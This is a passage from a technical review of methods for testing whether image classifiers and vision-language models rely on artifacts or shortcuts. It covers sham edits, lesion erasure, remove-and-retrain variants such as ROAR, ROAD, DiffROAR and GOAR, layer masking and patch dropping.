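| Lesion erased | 35 of 64 (55%) |
| Never had a lesion | 23 of 64 (36%) |

By this rough measure, erasing a lesion moved the readings a little over 60% of the way from "lesion present" to "no lesion". The remaining gap could be due to signs of disease outside the outline, such as swelling, or to an outline that was too tight. The physicians gave no reasons. Some questions were also general ("Is there an abnormality?"), so "yes" could be correct because of something else in the image.

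The erasures worked best in colonoscopy, where the physicians reported a finding in 3 of 12 readings of erased images and 2 of 12 readings of lesion-free images, so the frontier models' results on polyps are the most reliable part of the comparison. Together, the nine models found 96% of the polyps in 83 original images and still reported 45% of them after erasure. In the other image types, some of the findings that the models reported after erasure may have been real. On 13 erased images where the physicians mostly still saw a finding, the frontier models reported one 82% of the time, compared with 26% on the 10 images that both physicians judged clean.

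The models' answers on healthy images support the same conclusion. The frontier models reported a finding on 9% to 31% of images that had never contained a lesion, compared with 41% to 62% of images whose lesions had been erased. If they had answered from the question alone, the two rates should have been similar. Either the erased images still held signs of disease or the models treated the filled tissue as abnormal.

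A low ESG can therefore mean that the model ignores the evidence, that the evidence is still in the image, or that the model never recognised the finding. MedScope-4B answered "no" on all 48 X-rays of a collapsed lung in one external test set, so erasing the finding could not change a "yes" to a "no". In a shortcut test, an incomplete erasure could leave a faint outline of the ruler on the skin, which would make a model that relies on rulers look less reliant on them than it is.

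### What abstaining can and cannot improve

A developer can reduce false reports on erased images by making a model refer more cases to a doctor. Gurram proves a limit on how much this can raise the ESG. Suppose that a rule decides whether to refer a case using only some signals S from the model, such as its confidence. Then:

ESG ≤ TV(S after the lesion is erased, S after the control area is erased)

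TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the two kinds of image in the probability that the signal falls in any one set of values. For example, suppose the model's confidence is always either high or low, and is low on 60% of the erased images and 20% of the control-edited ones. Referring every low-confidence case gives an ESG of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, and no other rule based on that signal can do better. Referring every case gives 1 − 1 = 0. The proof uses the fact that processing a signal cannot make two groups easier to tell apart.

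Gurram also tried 270 decision rules on the validation images. None met the criteria, which included raising the ESG by at least 0.02 in both halves of the data. On images edited with TELEA, some rules raised a clinical score, which rewards referral, from 0.444 to 0.686. The ESG stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.600 without the rules. If a benchmark had reported only the clinical score, these rules would have appeared to improve the model's use of the image.

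### An editor told to change nothing

The study of chain-of-thought explanations used the simplest sham, an instruction to preserve the picture. Its researchers wanted to know whether vision-language models mention the objects that affect their answers, so they removed one object at a time with Qwen-Image-Edit, a generative editor. Each question asks whether a sentence follows from a photograph, contradicts it or does neither. To measure the change in the answer, they used total variation distance again, this time between the model's probabilities for the three answers before and after the edit:

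shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities)

If the probabilities went from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the shift would be ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10.

The control used one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 500 examples. In one mode, the model answered directly and then explained its answer. In the other, it wrote out a chain of thought before answering. The last row is calculated from the mean shifts.

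| | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift, editor told to change nothing | 0.0348 | 0.0787 |
| Mean shift, object removed | 0.0960 | 0.1381 |
| Difference | 0.0612 | 0.0595 |
| Most likely answer changed, no-change edit | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Most likely answer changed, object removed | 9.4% | 13.8% |
| Editor's share of the total shift | 36% | 57% |

The editor alone produced more than a third of the shift when the model answered directly and more than half when it used chain of thought. The researchers conclude that the editor's traces do not explain the whole effect, and the confidence intervals for the difference support this, since they exclude zero in both modes (0.0424 to 0.0807 and 0.0277 to 0.0919). But the raw shift is a poor estimate of how much the model depends on the object.

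Object removal shifted the answers 44% more with chain of thought, but the control shows that the extra shift comes from the model's response to being given a redrawn picture, not from greater sensitivity to what is in it. After the editor's effect is subtracted, removing the object adds about 0.06 in either mode.

One possible reason is that a tiny change in the image alters an early word of the reasoning, which then changes the rest of the text. If the model picks its words partly at random, the answer could also change without any edit. Running the model twice on the same unedited photograph would show how much of the 0.0787 comes from this randomness.

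### The same background, swapped for another like it

A sham edit can also replace the artifact with another of the same kind. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) studies how long a visual cue keeps its influence inside a classifier. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background is a shortcut. The real edit moves a bird from land to water or from water to land, and the sham edit moves it to a different background of the same kind.

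Wang and Lu did not compare the scores of the edited pictures directly. They ran the classifier on the original and on the edited picture, and then copied the internal values for the background from the edited run into the original one, one layer at a time. For each layer, they measured how much of the effect of the real edit this reproduced:

share reproduced = (original score − score after copying) ÷ (original score − score with the cue removed)

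With the real edit, copying at an early layer undid most of the background's influence, while copying at a late layer undid little, as the influence had by then spread to other parts of the network. Neither the sham edit nor copying values from randomly chosen regions produced this pattern. Copying values from regions next to the cue gave an intermediate result. Wang and Lu graph and describe these results but give no number for the sham edit, so a reader cannot work out how much of the effect came from the editing.

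The choice of images also favours the real edit. Wang and Lu kept only images where the real edit lowered the classifier's score by at least 0.5 (measured before conversion to a probability). Some of these drops probably came from peculiarities of the particular new background. The sham edits were not filtered this way, so they would look weaker even if the classifier treated both kinds of swap alike.

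Their editing method does avoid one problem with generative editors. It keeps the object's original pixels, which limits the damage to the edited region, although it can leave a seam around the object. For Waterbirds, they kept the bird's pixels and replaced the layer behind it. For a collection of dog photographs without separate layers, they used a generative tool to remove the dog from another photograph, then pasted the original dog onto the empty scene. They rejected pictures in which the part meant to stay the same had changed by more than about 1% of the brightness range.

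### Why a sham can be too gentle

A sham edit usually changes a picture less than the real edit does. Redrawing a backpack as the same backpack is easier than filling in the wall behind it, and replacing one forest with another changes the picture less than replacing it with a lake, even though both swaps cover the same area. Gurram's control edits match the erasures in shape, tool and texture, but they replace ordinary tissue with ordinary tissue, while an erasure may remove a bright tumour. A sham this mild can understate the editor's effect, just as masking the dark corner of an X-ray can understate the effect of a mask.

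Results in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* suggest how large the error could be. A small language model classified the removed objects as relevant or irrelevant to the question. Removing an irrelevant object shifted direct answers by about 0.053 and chain-of-thought answers by about 0.119, both about 1.5 times the shift from the no-change edit. Removing a relevant object shifted them by 0.122 and 0.178, so the shifts from irrelevant removals were 43% and 67% as large. The comparison is rough, because the irrelevant removals came from the full set of examples, not just the 500 in the control, and an object that seems irrelevant may still tell the model something about the scene.

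Matching real and sham edits by how much they change the pixels, as with control regions, reduces the problem. Where no sham is strong enough, it helps to report both a gentle one, such as the no-change run, and a harsher one, such as the removal of an irrelevant object of the same size. The gap that remains after subtracting the gentle sham's effect is likely to be too large, provided the real edit removed the artifact completely. If the editor left part of the artifact behind, that shrinks the gap while the gentle sham still inflates it. Only people who know what to look for, like Gurram's physicians, can check whether any of the artifact remains.

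## Removing features and retraining the model

Placebo and sham edits keep the model fixed and estimate how much of its response comes from the edited images being unfamiliar. Retraining instead makes these images familiar by training a new model only on them, so a loss of accuracy should have some other cause.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this idea to evaluate attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a model's prediction. Researchers usually evaluated these methods with an ablation test, deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the fall in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues objected that, without retraining the model, researchers could not tell whether accuracy fell because the deleted pixels held information the model needed or because the model had never seen images with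 holes in them.

### Remove and retrain, step by step

Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with a fixed average colour. Make further versions of both sets with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
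3. Train a new network of the same design on each altered training set, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set altered in the same way.
5. Train five networks for every setting and average their accuracy, because two runs on the same data give slightly different networks.

A good attribution method should make accuracy fall steeply. Hooker and colleagues compare the fall with those produced by two controls, a random ranking of the pixels and a Sobel filter, which is a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges. Neither control uses the trained network, so a method that describes the network should make accuracy fall more steeply than both.

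The random control shows why retraining matters. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. New networks trained on pictures edited this way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object.

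Three common attribution methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) seemed to work well without retraining. With retraining, replacing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than replacing random pixels, both on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better than random selection.

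The 63-point difference between 0.5% and 63.53% does not cleanly measure how much the strange images disturbed the original network, because retraining does more than accustom a network to grey speckle. The new network may also learn to recognise objects another way, for example from coarse colours instead of textures that need neighbouring pixels. Some of the difference may therefore come from the original network losing evidence it depended on.

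### Sixteen features, four of them informative

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features mattered. Each example has 16 numbers, generated like this:

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

Here z is a hidden random number that determines the label, η is random noise shared by all 16 features, and ε is separate noise for each feature. The lists a and d are the same for every example. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features depend on z.

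The ROAR paper tests the method on a linear model by removing features in three orders: the correct ranking, a random one and the worst possible one, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under the worst ranking, as if that ranking had put important features first. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone and the informative ones began to disappear, which showed that the ranking was bad.

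But the original model did use some of those uninformative features. Suppose the nonzero entries of a and d are 1 and ε is 0. Then feature 1 is 0.1z + η and feature 5 is η. The noise η is much larger than the signal 0.1z, so a good linear model subtracts feature 5 from feature 1 to cancel the noise. If z = 1 and η = −0.5, feature 1 is −0.4 and feature 5 is −0.5. The difference is 0.1, which is positive, so the model gives the right label. If a researcher replaces feature 5 with its average of 0, the difference becomes −0.4 and the model gives the wrong label.

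Feature 5 alone carries no information about the label, but the original model relied on it to cancel noise. A retrained model can use feature 6 for this instead. The retrained curve therefore shows that the data are just as useful without feature 5, while the other curve shows that the original model fails without it.

### A different model, and features that stand in for each other

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that a test of an explanation should keep both the model and the kind of input fixed. Editing test images changes the kind of input, and retraining changes the model.

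Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those inputs weren't useful to the original model or other inputs contain the same information.

Suppose dermatologists tend to use a ruler and surgical ink on the same patients. A model trained without one artifact can rely on the other, so accuracy falls only when both are removed. ROAR partly handles this by removing more and more pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant feature goes. A researcher who removes one named artifact cannot look for such a drop, and can remove only artifacts that somebody has thought of.

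### When the hole gives away the label

Retraining also lets a network learn from the alterations themselves. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object's pixels, so removing them leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives a good method a bad rating.

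Their analysis uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask (the map of which pixels were replaced) and x′ the altered image. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known, and it offsets the second term only if the image hides where the mask was.

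In the left-or-right example, the full answer is one bit of information. Suppose the whole object is removed and the rest of the picture gives no information about the side. If the hole is grey, the mask is visible in the image, so knowing the mask separately adds nothing. The total is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained network can score 100%. If the filling left no trace of the hole, the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the network would be guessing.

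The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone from CIFAR-10 pictures. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A second small network could identify almost without error which pixels had been replaced with a fixed colour. With fixed-colour filling, ROAR would largely measure the masks.

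### Filling holes so that retraining becomes unnecessary

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and add a little random noise. They call this noisy linear imputation:

new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) ÷ 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) ÷ 12 + noise

The weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.70 and the diagonal ones 0.60, the new pixel gets 2.80/6 + 2.40/12 = 0.67, plus noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, each missing pixel adds an equation, and a computer solves the equations together. Without the noise, a network could spot the filled-in pixels because they would be exact weighted averages of their neighbours. The detection network made many more mistakes about which pixels were original when the missing ones were filled in this way.

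They then compared how different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods. One version removes the most relevant pixels first, so a good method should cause a steep fall. Another removes the least relevant first, so a good method should cause hardly any fall. The table gives the rank correlation between versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear filling |
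|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the fixed colour, the best method depended on whether the most or least relevant pixels were removed first. One of four variants of integrated gradients ranked last in the first case and first in the second. With the new filling, the two rankings mostly agreed, and retraining made little difference to them. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining step and call the result remove and debias (ROAD). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Results from over 1,000 more networks, trained on larger photographs of food, supported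 the same conclusions.

This is good evidence that researchers can skip retraining when ranking attribution methods, but weaker evidence that they can skip it when measuring how strongly a classifier relies on a ruler. If the filled images lowered accuracy by an extra ten points for all eight methods, the ranking would not change, but every measured fall would be ten points too large. Averaging neighbours also works best for small or scattered holes. In the middle of a ruler-sized strip all the neighbours are missing, so the method produces a smooth noisy band without hairs or pores, which may well be unlike the images a skin classifier was trained on.

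### High scores that have nothing to do with the model

Low accuracy after retraining shows that the removed pixels held information about the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that it may reveal nothing about the original model. The proof uses two-pixel images in which the first pixel equals the label and the second is random. Suppose a badly trained model uses only the second pixel, and an attribution method correctly ranks that pixel as the most important. Removing it leaves the first pixel, so a retrained network scores 100% and the method gets the worst possible rating. A method that ignores the model and always picks the first pixel lowers the retrained network's accuracy to 50% and gets the best possible rating.

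Something similar happens with real pictures. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before using them. Blurring spreads each score over the neighbouring pixels without using the model or the picture, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another smoothing filter did so in 74. When the removed pixels were filled in with ROAD's method, the counts were 78 and 76, so better filling does not fix this problem.

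Blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, and removing clumps lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. To isolate this effect, Song and colleagues removed random parts of photographs of 200 bird species, either as scattered pixels or as one solid rectangle of the same area, and retrained the networks. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share of the picture removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
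|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of removal uses a model. Scattered holes leave a sample of every part of the bird, while a rectangle can hide the whole head. This difference may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

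The shape of the removed region matters just as much when the target is an artifact. A ruler is a solid strip, so removing scattered random pixels would be far too mild a control. A better control is to remove an equally large strip of skin from each of the same photographs and train another network on them. If accuracy falls by three points in both cases, the ruler held no more information about the label than an ordinary strip of skin.

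Another distortion comes from features that two classes share. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the sign issue. Suppose a feature appears in 20 pictures of class A and 80 of class B. It is evidence for B, so an attribution method gives it a high score in the B pictures and a negative score in the A pictures. ROAR removes the highest scores first, which deletes the feature from the B pictures and leaves it in the A pictures. Before the removal, a picture with the feature had a 20% chance of being A. Afterwards, any picture that still has the feature is certain to be A. The retrained network learns this, and the accuracy it gains makes the attribution method look worse than it is.

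### Later variants

Several groups have changed the procedure to avoid these problems. DiffROAR, which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, introduced, trains two new networks. One sees only the pixels that the attribution method ranks highest, and the other sees only an equal number of those it ranks lowest:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k% of pixels

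A random ranking gives zero on average. Ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet gave negative values when k was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less predictive of the label than those with the smallest. Networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes gave positive values.

Both terms in the subtraction involve the same kind of blanking, much as an artifact edit and its placebo involve the same kind of editing. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the blanked regions with random noise instead of zeros. This does not rule out leakage through the mask, because noise can be as easy to detect as black. The two masks also keep regions of different shapes, so one may reveal more about the label than the other.

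The main assumption of both ROAR and DiffROAR, as Shah and colleagues state, is that the retrained models learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but they also built a dataset that does not require this assumption. Each picture has one block with a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and another with a meaningless square pattern. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions, which showed without retraining that they used the digit. An edit that changes no predictions is easier to interpret than one that changes many, because neither reliance on the edited block nor the strangeness of the edited image has had an effect, unless the two cancel. The networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, so the attribution method was at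 fault.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that ROAR removes each pixel either entirely or not at all. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One attribution map scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, matching the true differences, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. Either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy falls only when both are gone, and ROAR rates the two maps equally.

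GOAR subtracts the attribution map from the image in increasing amounts. It then adds slight noise and uses a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise from images, to make the result look natural. It retrains the network for each amount and counts the images misclassified at that amount or any smaller one. Park and colleagues compared each test with six measures of the right answer on three datasets of numbers instead of pictures, where they knew which features mattered. In all 18 comparisons, GOAR's results correlated positively with the right answer and ROAR's correlated negatively.

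When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every attribution method scored worse than random, because the retrained networks had learned to recognise traces of the subtraction, such as grid patterns. They warn that the diffusion model may also miss smooth, large-scale traces. This is a reason to check erasures carefully in an artifact test. The faint outline of an erased ruler might not affect the original model, but a network trained on thousands of such outlines can learn to associate them with a label.

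Cai and colleagues try to stay closer to the original model. They keep only the top-ranked pixels, freeze the audited network, and retrain just its last layer on 10% of the training images. This is about 100 times as fast as full retraining and leaves the network's internal features unchanged. But the new last layer can weigh those features differently, so a feature that the original network computed but ignored may become important.

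On three small image datasets, integrated gradients came first in every version of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their tests, because integrated gradients should do well in theory. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since the tests are meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did no better than random, which Cai and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the method. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels instead of removing them, and found that this barely separated good methods from bad ones.

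Retraining remains in use despite these criticisms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that retraining takes so much computation that it is limited to small scale, but considers it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unusual inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAR on CIFAR-10 to support a new attribution method. With half of the pixels removed, the retrained network's accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any competing method, and the paper concludes that its method best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. Given the blurring experiments, that conclusion would need a check on how clumped the removed pixels were. Even then, the result would mainly concern the information in the pictures rather than the model's decisions.

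### What a ruler-free model can show

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of melanomas and 1,000 of moles, with rulers in 400 of the melanoma pictures and 100 of the mole pictures. A classifier trained on them is 90% accurate on similar test photographs. The developer then removes every ruler from both sets without leaving a trace, trains a new classifier and again measures 90% accuracy.

This shows that a network of this design can predict the label in these photographs without rulers, so the developer can replace the old classifier with the new one without losing accuracy. The old classifier may still have relied on rulers, which are easy to recognise, while the new one had to learn subtler signs such as an irregular border. The two would be equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the old one might raise the melanoma score of a harmless mole by 0.30 whenever a ruler lies beside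 it.

This test does not use the old classifier. In ROAR, the old classifier supplies the attribution scores used to choose which pixels to remove, but here the developer chooses the region because it contains a ruler. If the ruler model, the strip model and the mixed model from the opening example had all learned from the same photographs, the retraining test would give the same result for each of them.

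How the developer removes the rulers also matters. Covering each one with a grey strip would leave strips on 400 of the melanomas and 100 of the moles. A network that called every photograph with a strip a melanoma, and every other photograph a mole, would be right 400 + 900 = 1,300 times out of 2,000, or 65% of the time. It could have reached the same accuracy by using the rulers this way, so the unchanged accuracy would wrongly suggest that the rulers carried no useful information. Adding grey strips to 300 of the moles without rulers would put strips on 400 photographs of each class and reduce this rule's accuracy to 50%. Erasing the rulers with an image editor has the same weakness as covering them, since networks can often detect the editor's traces.

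The developer could instead train only on the 600 melanomas and 900 moles without rulers. This avoids editing the images, but accuracy may fall just because the training set is smaller and has a different balance of classes. A fair comparison needs a second model trained on 600 melanomas and 900 moles drawn at random from all the photographs.

If retraining without the rulers lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%, and retraining without a same-sized strip of skin doesn't lower it, the rulers carried information that the network could not get elsewhere. The original classifier probably used that information, because training favors whatever improves predictions. The four-point drop doesn't measure how much a ruler changes the score of any one photograph, or show whether the information was legitimate. For example, rulers might mark larger spots, and a doctor would consider size.

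The same distinction applies to the network that Bissoto and colleagues trained on photographs with the spot blacked out. Its accuracy does not show that a classifier trained on whole photographs uses the area around the spot.

| Procedure | Whose predictions count | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the test images only | The audited model's | Does this edit change this model's output, for whatever reason? |
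| ROAD | The audited model's | Which attribution method finds the pixels whose removal hurts this model most, when the holes are hard to see? |
| ROAR | A new model's | How well can a network of this design predict the label without the top-ranked pixels? |
| Keep and retrain | A new model's | How well can it predict the label from the top-ranked pixels alone? |
| DiffROAR | Two new models' | Do the top-ranked pixels predict the label better than the bottom-ranked ones? |
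| Retrain only the last layer | The audited model's, with a new last layer | Do the kept pixels still produce internal features that predict the label? |
| Remove the artifact and retrain | A new model's | Can a network of this design predict the label as well without the artifact? |

An auditor can still use a ruler-free classifier as a comparison when testing the old classifier on edited images. Suppose that pasting a ruler beside a mole raises the old classifier's score by 0.30 and the ruler-free classifier's score by 0.12. The ruler-free classifier could not have learned to associate rulers with melanoma, so its 0.12 increase must have other causes. The remaining 0.18 is an estimate of the effect of what the old classifier learned about rulers.

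The estimate assumes that the two classifiers react equally to pasted objects. Retraining can break that assumption. The ResNet of Jain and colleagues, for example, became much less sensitive to blanked patches after training on them. The new classifier should therefore be trained on photographs taken without rulers, not on photographs with patches pasted over the rulers. Training several classifiers of each kind would show how much of the 0.18 could come from variation between training runs.

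## Masking methods and training that make edits less unusual

Researchers use placebo edits, sham edits and comparisons with a ruler-free classifier to try to subtract a model's reaction to unusual images. They can also try to make the reaction smaller, either by removing a region in a way that disturbs the existing network less or by training a network on edited images until such images are no longer unusual to it. Training, however, produces a different model from the one being audited.

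### Masking inside a convolutional network

A vision transformer can skip a patch if a researcher drops its token, as Jain and colleagues did, but a convolutional network needs a number at every position. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, offer a substitute called layer masking. It hides the region again at every layer instead of painting over it once:

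1. Set the hidden cells to zero, then fill those next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours. Repeat inwards until the filled band is as wide as the layer's filter.
2. Run the layer with its original weights.
3. Mark each output cell as visible if the filter touched at least one visible cell, and as hidden otherwise.
4. Pass the output and the new mask to the next layer, and start again.
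5. Near the end of the network, where it averages each feature over the whole picture, average over the visible cells only.

Filling the hidden cells prevents false edges. In the earlier example, a filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels returned −0.70 where skin with a brightness of 0.70 met a black rectangle. With layer masking, the first hidden cell gets a value of about 0.70, so the filter returns about zero. The last step prevents dilution. If 20 of 49 cells were hidden and the network still divided by 49, every feature would shrink by about 41%.

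Balasubramanian and Feizi removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet pictures and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy as they removed more. With layer masking, accuracy stayed above 70% when half of the patches were removed. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which would be 1 for a network that was always right.

| Order of removal | Black patches | Grey patches | Layer masking |
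|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most relevant first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least relevant first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

With black or grey patches, removing random parts of the picture did more damage than removing the most relevant parts, which lost evidence cannot explain. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to random removal leaving scattered squares that look like a maze or a crossword, while the relevant parts form one solid region. With layer masking, removing the most relevant parts did more damage than removing random ones, as expected.

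Most of the benefit comes from the filling. Averaged over several ways of dividing up the image, the area was 0.440 for grey patches, 0.450 for layer masking with zeros instead of the filling, and 0.560 for the full method.

A network can also identify a masked object from the shape of the mask, for example by answering "sunglasses" when it sees a black region shaped like sunglasses. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the labelled object in each picture, then destroyed the mask's outline by cutting it into quarters and moving each to the opposite corner. Of the three methods, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one, so the ResNet-50 relied on the outline least under layer masking. A ruler test could have the same problem. If a classifier has learned to associate long rectangles with melanoma, a black strip over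 the ruler might keep the score high, and the test would miss the shortcut.

Grey patches can work better than layer masking on a network trained with them. For one such ResNet-50, the area for random removal was 0.723 with grey patches and 0.605 with layer masking. An auditor who doesn't know how a network was trained should therefore try both methods on regions that should not matter, and use the one that changes the predictions less.

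### Dropping one patch at a time

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, published in April 2026, turns token dropping into a search for shortcuts. The method divides a picture into 196 patches, drops one token at a time and records how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. It then compares the patches inside a box that annotators drew around the object with those outside it:

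- M-TSI = largest fall outside the box ÷ largest fall inside the box
- A-TSI = average fall outside the box ÷ average fall inside the box

A value above 1 means the surroundings mattered more than the object. The study applied both measures to three versions of the same transformer, one trained with labels from the start and two pretrained without labels, using DINO and MAE respectively. It left out 11,221 ImageNet pictures because the box covered nearly the whole picture. On the 26,317 remaining pictures that all three models classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. On the 12,458 that at least one model misclassified, the means were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84 respectively.

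In some pictures with high values, the most influential patches lay on a watermark. In a case study on mammograms, some of the influential patches lay outside the breast, for example on chest fat. Other high values are less suspicious. The classes "space bar", "ping-pong ball" and "puck" ranked highest for all three models, but these objects are tiny and their surroundings are a reasonable clue. The measures capture reliance on anything outside the box, whether or not it is a shortcut.

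This design has no placebo, though the ratio serves as a rough one. Suppose dropping an average patch lowers confidence by 0.04 inside the box and 0.01 outside, giving an A-TSI of 0.01 ÷ 0.04 = 0.25. If the model also lost 0.02 whenever any token was missing, the ratio would be 0.03 ÷ 0.06 = 0.50. General edit sensitivity therefore moves A-TSI towards 1, and differences between models may partly reflect how well each tolerates missing tokens.

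M-TSI also depends on the size of the box. For the supervised model, the mean M-TSI on correctly classified pictures was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 patches and 0.51 when it covered more than 120. The study concludes that M-TSI detects shortcuts better when objects are small, but part of the difference may arise because the largest of 170 values tends to exceed the largest of 50.

As a check, the study added noise inside or outside the object in 4,375 pictures and computed a similar ratio. The two methods agreed on whether the ratio exceeded 1 in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if each method independently put 85% of the pictures below 1, they would agree on 74.5% by chance.

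Dropping single patches can also miss an artifact that spans several. If the model can recognise a watermark from any one of its ten patches, dropping them one at a time won't change the output. An auditor who suspects the model relies on a ruler should drop all of the ruler's patches together, then drop the same number of skin patches as a control.

### Putting a limit on the edit's share

Another option for a fixed model is to keep an ordinary edit and calculate how much of the damage it could have caused by itself. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, blurred pixels in ImageNet pictures and measured the accuracy that a ResNet-50 lost. Let F be the loss when the most important pixels go first and U the loss when the least important go first. They then repeated both tests with masks borrowed from other pictures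 and shifted by 10 to 100 pixels, which gives F′ and U′. In simplified form:

part of F due to the edit itself ≤ U + (F′ − U′)

Blurring unimportant pixels removes little evidence, so U is at least as large as the edit's own effect in that test. The bracket corrects for the difference in shape between the two mask types and is set to zero if negative. If F = 0.10, U = 0.02, F′ = 0.05 and U′ = 0.04, the edit itself accounts for at most 0.03 of F, and lost evidence for 0.07 to 0.10.

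The limits were tight enough for Brocki and Chung to rank four attribution methods, all of which beat a random ranking. The formula assumes that both kinds of borrowed mask hide the same amount of evidence. Solid masks usually hide more than scattered ones, as Song and colleagues found with birds. If the masks for the most important pixels are the more solid ones, the formula overestimates the edit's effect, which makes the limit looser but still valid.

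Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, multiply the model's score for each edited picture by an estimate of how normal the picture looks, from 0 for a fully grey picture to 1 for the original. This gives strange pictures less weight in an explanation, but it doesn't show what the model would have predicted if they had looked normal.

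### Training on randomly masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, study text classifiers and question the usual reason for worrying about unusual inputs. They argue that when a researcher replaces words and a given trained model's confidence falls, the replacement clearly caused the fall. The problem they see is that people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model's response to an input unlike its training data depends heavily on its random starting weights and its designers' choices.

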